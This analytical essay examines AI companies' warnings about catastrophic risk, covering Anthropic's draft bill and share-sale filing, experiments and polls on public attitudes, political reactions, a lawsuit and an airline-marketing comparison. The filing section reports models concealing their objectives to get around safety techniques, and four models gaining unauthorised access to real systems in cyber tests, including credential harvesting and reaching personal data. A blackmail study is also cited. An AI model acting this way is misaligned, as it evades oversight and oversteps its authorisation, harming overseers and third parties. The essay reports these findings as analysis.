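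Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the company had put its published proposals into legislative language because congressional offices wanted to see how they might look. He added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains. That seems right even if Anthropic privately wanted more, since lawmakers often start negotiating from such a text.

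Other requests, particularly those for an antitrust exemption and tighter controls on chips for China, fit the charge of excluding rivals more closely. Anthropic defends the chip controls on security grounds, but they could also serve to exclude rivals. Whatever the motive, developers had won little from Congress by December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Alexander might take that as a sign that regulatory capture would have been a foolish plan, but companies could still have had that plan.

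### Preparing to sell shares

The timing of the warnings made critics suspicious. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). The same month, it called recursive self-improvement plausible and proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor took advantage of the pause. OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028 and suggested an international body that could slow development. This talk of a slowdown looked to Marcus like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash".

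The Associated Press analysis suggested that the companies hoped to influence policy before the November midterm elections, as well as to raise money from nervous stock market investors. It reported that they saw Jacob Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

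Timing alone is weak evidence that the warnings are marketing, because these companies are almost always raising money. AFP notes that OpenAI had been asking since 2023 for an international authority able to limit the growth of AI capability. The warnings also had other causes in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic's share sale explains the warnings better than these causes do, they should have presented danger to investors as a sign of value and faded once the company had the money.

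Unlike those who argue that fear excites investors, Marcus thinks the companies wanted to calm the public, which would lead them to stress their own caution. Anthropic did this after Coxon resigned, pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The headline presents Coxon's warning as a nuisance for the share sale. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical column, took a similar view. It called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how the lawyers would handle it.

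#### What Anthropic told investors

The filing, made public on 26 October, included the warning about risks to humanity. Nolan adds that Anthropic acknowledged such concerns "within our organization". Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they were behaving as intended. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

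According to Mills, Anthropic also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

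These passages are weak evidence of motive, because the law requires companies to disclose material risks. They are more useful for judging whether the warnings are true, because investigators can check whether a break-in happened and investors can sue over false statements in a filing. The account of the four models is therefore more reliable than a speech about what AI may do in 2030, though it describes a much smaller danger.

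The rest of the filing is more revealing, because the company had more freedom there. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which combines danger and power just as Serazio describes. But Mowshowitz found that elsewhere in the filing Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary problem, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If its leaders had thought that warning of extinction would help sell shares, they would have had good reason to say more about it.

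Mowshowitz also says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. The company told investors that without this it would lose to its rivals. In September Amodei had given the same process as a reason for developers to slow down. The two statements are consistent, given Anthropic's view that it can't slow down unless its rivals do too. But each audience heard the part most likely to please it, which was restraint for the public and winning for investors.

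This is the clearest sign in the filing that commercial interests affect what Anthropic emphasises. It weakens the claim that the company used warnings of extinction to sell shares, and supports Marcus's milder suggestion that it wanted to look responsible while staying in the race. Chakravorti would like AI companies to produce a second prospectus about the risks to people other than shareholders. This would let readers compare what a company tells the public with what it tells its shareholders.

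Anthropic's leaders may also have less need to please shareholders than most executives. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. Investors' opinions still matter, because they can sell their shares and Anthropic will need more capital to pay for computing power.

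The warnings continued in the first weeks after the sale. Amodei published his second essay on pacing, asked Congress again for regulation and announced the delay in training. A company that had used the danger only to raise money could have dropped the subject once it had the money. But a few weeks is a short test, and Anthropic still has a share price to protect.

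## What the public and politicians take from the two stories

Researchers can study how the public responds to developers' warnings through experiments or polls. In an experiment, they give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare the answers, so they can attribute a clear difference to the texts. A poll shows how common an opinion is but not what caused it. Most of the evidence comes from polls. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, while only 12.4 percent used survey experiments.

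### One sitting with the danger story

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested the effect of wording. Critics complain that saying AI "thinks" or "decides" gives readers an exaggerated idea of what it can do. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no training in computer science through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers analysed responses from 815 people who had passed a reading test.

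Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the systems that recommend films and products, written with or without human-like wording. The results favoured the wording having no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

The researchers added the fifth group, "Doomsday", to check that one reading session could change people's views. Its 97 members read excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a 2023 *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's study of models that blackmail. Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The evidence for both changes was strong. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change, and the result for loss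 of human control was inconclusive.

That last result may reflect a change in the questions, though it is still surprising because loss of control was a main subject of the texts. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading. One statement beforehand was that people might rely too much on AI. One afterward was that they might be unable to turn it off, which is harder to agree with. The questions about safety testing also changed. The four neutral groups answered the same questions, so their results offer a rough check on the effect of these changes.

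| Outcome | Change after the danger texts | Average change after the neutral texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Safety testing works | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Humans may lose control | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| AI will replace human workers (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By this comparison, the danger texts made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference shrinks to about 0.2 when the comparison includes only people who read about language models.

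The experiment can't show which of the three texts changed people's minds or whether the change lasted until the next day. The fall in confidence in testing should still interest developers. Anthropic published its blackmail study to show that tests can find dangerous behaviour, but people who read about it alongside other warnings trusted tests less afterwards.

### Social progress and Pandora's box

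Earlier experiments compared a "social progress" frame, in which AI improves people's lives, with a "Pandora's box" frame, in which it gets out of control. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a University of Delaware thesis, used four edited versions of a newspaper article about software that recognises emotions. The versions described benefits, dangers, both or neither. Among 176 students, neither frame had a detectable effect by itself. Students who read both felt more hopeful and enthusiastic, but this was one significant result among many tests and could be due to chance. The dangers were also fairly mild, such as employers finding out that their staff were bored.

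In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the same frames on a national sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020, using a single sentence for each. The gloomy sentence said that, according to some people, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 among people who read the gloomy sentence, 2.50 among those who read neither sentence and 2.59 among those who read the hopeful one. Only the difference between the gloomy and hopeful groups was statistically significant. Pictures made no difference on their own, but the gap widened to about half a point when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of Alexa and Siri and the gloomy one with pictures of film villains.

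Longer texts had larger effects. In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen had about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI. Two of the three groups then read a mock news article of about 400 words, one positive and the other negative. On a seven-point scale, the positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67.

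This is also the best available test of whether the danger frame affects support for regulation. The negative article made people much less keen on AI but only slightly more supportive of regulating it. Those who read it rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important than did people who read only the definition. The positive article did not significantly reduce support for regulation.

The comparison with the definition-only group has a flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the definition-only group had no article to skip, so that group may have kept more of its impatient participants. The negative article was also more about errors, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction experiments used extinction headlines, but they measured people's fears, not their views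 on regulation.

### No good test of the race story

The closest thing to an experiment on race wording appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published in January 2019. Researchers told every participant that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, while others read a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking that such a race could lead to a catastrophic war.

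The appeal to stay ahead did little to change people's answers. The text with Musk's warning reduced support for greater US investment in military AI by 27 percent. Hawking's warning, which appealed to common humanity, had no such effect. Many participants saw no conflict between competing and cooperating, and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation with China also wanted more military investment.

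The experiment can't show what mentioning a race does, because even the comparison group read that a race was under way. It also measured support for military spending and international cooperation, not for rules on American developers. No known experiment has compared support for regulation among people who read articles describing a race between companies, a race between countries or no race. Politicians and executives who use the China argument against regulation may be persuading voters, but nobody has tested this properly.

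Talk of benefits may do more to weaken support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Palm and her colleagues found no such drop after their positive article, so the effect may depend on the topic.

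### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The longest comparable series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The latest answers in the table are from 22–28 June 2026.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
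| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT spread and the pause letter appeared. The share of people concerned then stayed at about half, even as developers issued many more warnings. But the June poll predates the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing, so it doesn't measure reactions to them.

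These numbers also depend on whether a survey offers a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that people often choose a middle answer when offered one, which shrinks the positive share. Only 9 percent chose the positive answer in both the Pew and Gallup surveys. But in all five surveys, more people were negative than positive.

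Questions about specific dangers produce higher figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about extinction. Concern also differs by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

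Young people use AI a lot but are not especially fond of it. Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise in a year, and Axios cites a separate Gallup finding that 22 percent of Generation Z are excited about it. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, a Pew report of 9 December (Park, 2026), found that young adults drove a rise in worries about the environment and education, so their concerns evidently extend beyond extinction.

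*The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic on 16 October, compared the public's expectations of AI with those of the company's own staff. In August, 91 percent of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. People who choose to work at Anthropic are likely to expect rapid progress, and they also benefit if others expect it. The gap suggests that years of talk about extremely powerful AI have not persuaded most Americans that it will arrive soon, though they can still worry about AI.

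### Speed, safety and China

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI is moving too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Neither finding shows what people would give up for a slower pace.

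Some pollsters have asked about that trade-off directly. In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean ceding the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In Semafor's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reported a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups that campaigns for AI rules and copyright protection. The coalition's interest in the result is a reason for caution, although the two polls agree.

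Yet many people also care about winning. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* sounds more emphatic, but its survey used a 0-to-10 scale on which 10 meant critical to the national interest. In the Pew survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over answered extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

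These results are compatible, because people can want their country to lead and still choose safety when they have to pick one. They may also doubt that their country has much of a lead. In a Pew survey, 36 percent of Americans said China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Brookings judges that American models are ahead, but a warning about "ceding the lead" may sound odd, or at least too late, to someone who believes China has already overtaken America.

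Support for regulation extends beyond countries that might be losing the race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and substantial in all seven. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but this correlation doesn't show whether the perceived risk caused the support.

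### Why a poll can't trace an opinion to the news

The jump in concern in 2023 coincided with the growth of danger language that researchers measured in the news after ChatGPT's release, but the coverage may not have caused it. In the same months, millions of people got their first chance to use a chatbot, and anyone who saw one invent a source or write a passable school essay had a reason to worry without reading a newspaper. Public concern can also lead to more alarming coverage, because anxious people seek out such articles and editors publish what their readers want.

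Since then, personal experience has given people more reasons to worry about AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (June 2026) reported Pew's finding that 49 percent of adults use chatbots and 40 percent expect AI to harm society. Some of those users have seen AI take over part of their work, and others have seen colleagues laid off. A hiring freeze can also make employees fear for their jobs, even if they haven't heard Amodei's forecast. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41 percent of employed people are somewhat or very worried that AI will cost them their job or some of their hours.

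Local data centres are another cause of hostility. Annenberg found that 49 percent of Americans oppose new ones in their area and 21 percent support them. Axios reports that opponents and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. Voters in one Missouri city removed half the council over a $6 billion project. Distrust of institutions also contributes to the hostility. In the Pew survey that The Next Web describes, 67 percent did not trust the government to regulate AI responsibly, and 59 percent did not trust companies to manage it.

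The sociologist Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, built an automated system that collects new answers every day. With enough answers, researchers could see whether opinion moved in the days after something like Coxon's post, though they would still have to separate the post's effect from that of everything else that happened that week. A stronger test would give randomly chosen people different news for several months and keep asking what they thought.

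### President Trump's change of tone

Politicians hear the same two stories, partly from lobbyists. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found three especially prominent frames for presenting AI to American policymakers: economic, geopolitical and ethical. The race between countries belongs to the geopolitical frame. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this race story limits ambitions for regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

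President Trump moved between the two stories in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei urged a slowdown, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

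In September Trump mocked the idea that AI could be dangerous. By November he had accepted it, but how much he would do about it still depended on the race. Voters in the Change Research poll had the opposite priorities, choosing stricter rules even if that somewhat reduced the American lead. The developers' warnings, public opinion and the midterm elections could all plausibly have changed his tone, but none of his remarks shows what did.

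### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

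The argument is that people who say their product might kill everyone should not be free to go on building it. But a general warning about future AI doesn't prove that a particular model is unsafe or that selling it is unfair. The companies can also point out that they asked for regulation. They are still in an awkward position, because in September other plaintiffs had accused four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

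A developer takes some risk when it issues a warning that opponents can quote in court. If the nonprofits win, or merely make the case expensive to defend, speaking openly about extinction will harm a developer. That risk would make such warnings more credible, but it might also lead sincere companies to keep quiet.

### The airline comparison

For commercial reasons, some advisers would like developers to talk less about danger. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that a company that keeps associating itself with safety reminds people that its industry is unsafe. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security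 during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that this convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe" for good.

Gioino accepts that Anthropic's warnings have impressed engineers, business customers and investors, but thinks they alarm the general public. Her best example is an Anthropic television commercial that showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. The commercials that Serazio studied, by contrast, were cheerful.

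Amodei had already rejected this explanation of the public's distrust, writing that people dislike AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, not because chief executives talk about risks. The experiments suggest he is too quick to dismiss the effect of warnings, since a few pages about danger lowered people's opinion of AI. But the experiments can't show that his own warnings, which got little of the news coverage in 2025, caused much of the distrust.

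The Pan Am example is also an imperfect fit for Anthropic. Pan Am told passengers they were safe until a bomb proved it wrong, whereas Anthropic already warns that AI may be dangerous. An accident would therefore make Anthropic's statements look more accurate, even if it hurt sales.

The more serious objection is that silence would hide real risks. Airlines could stop advertising safety because they still had to brief passengers before every flight, and regulators and accident investigators checked their work. AI developers face much weaker requirements and checks. Some laws require them to publish safety plans, but the public learned about the blackmail tests because Anthropic chose to release the results. Gioino's advice is about marketing, though, so a company could take the tombstones out of its commercials and still publish its test results.
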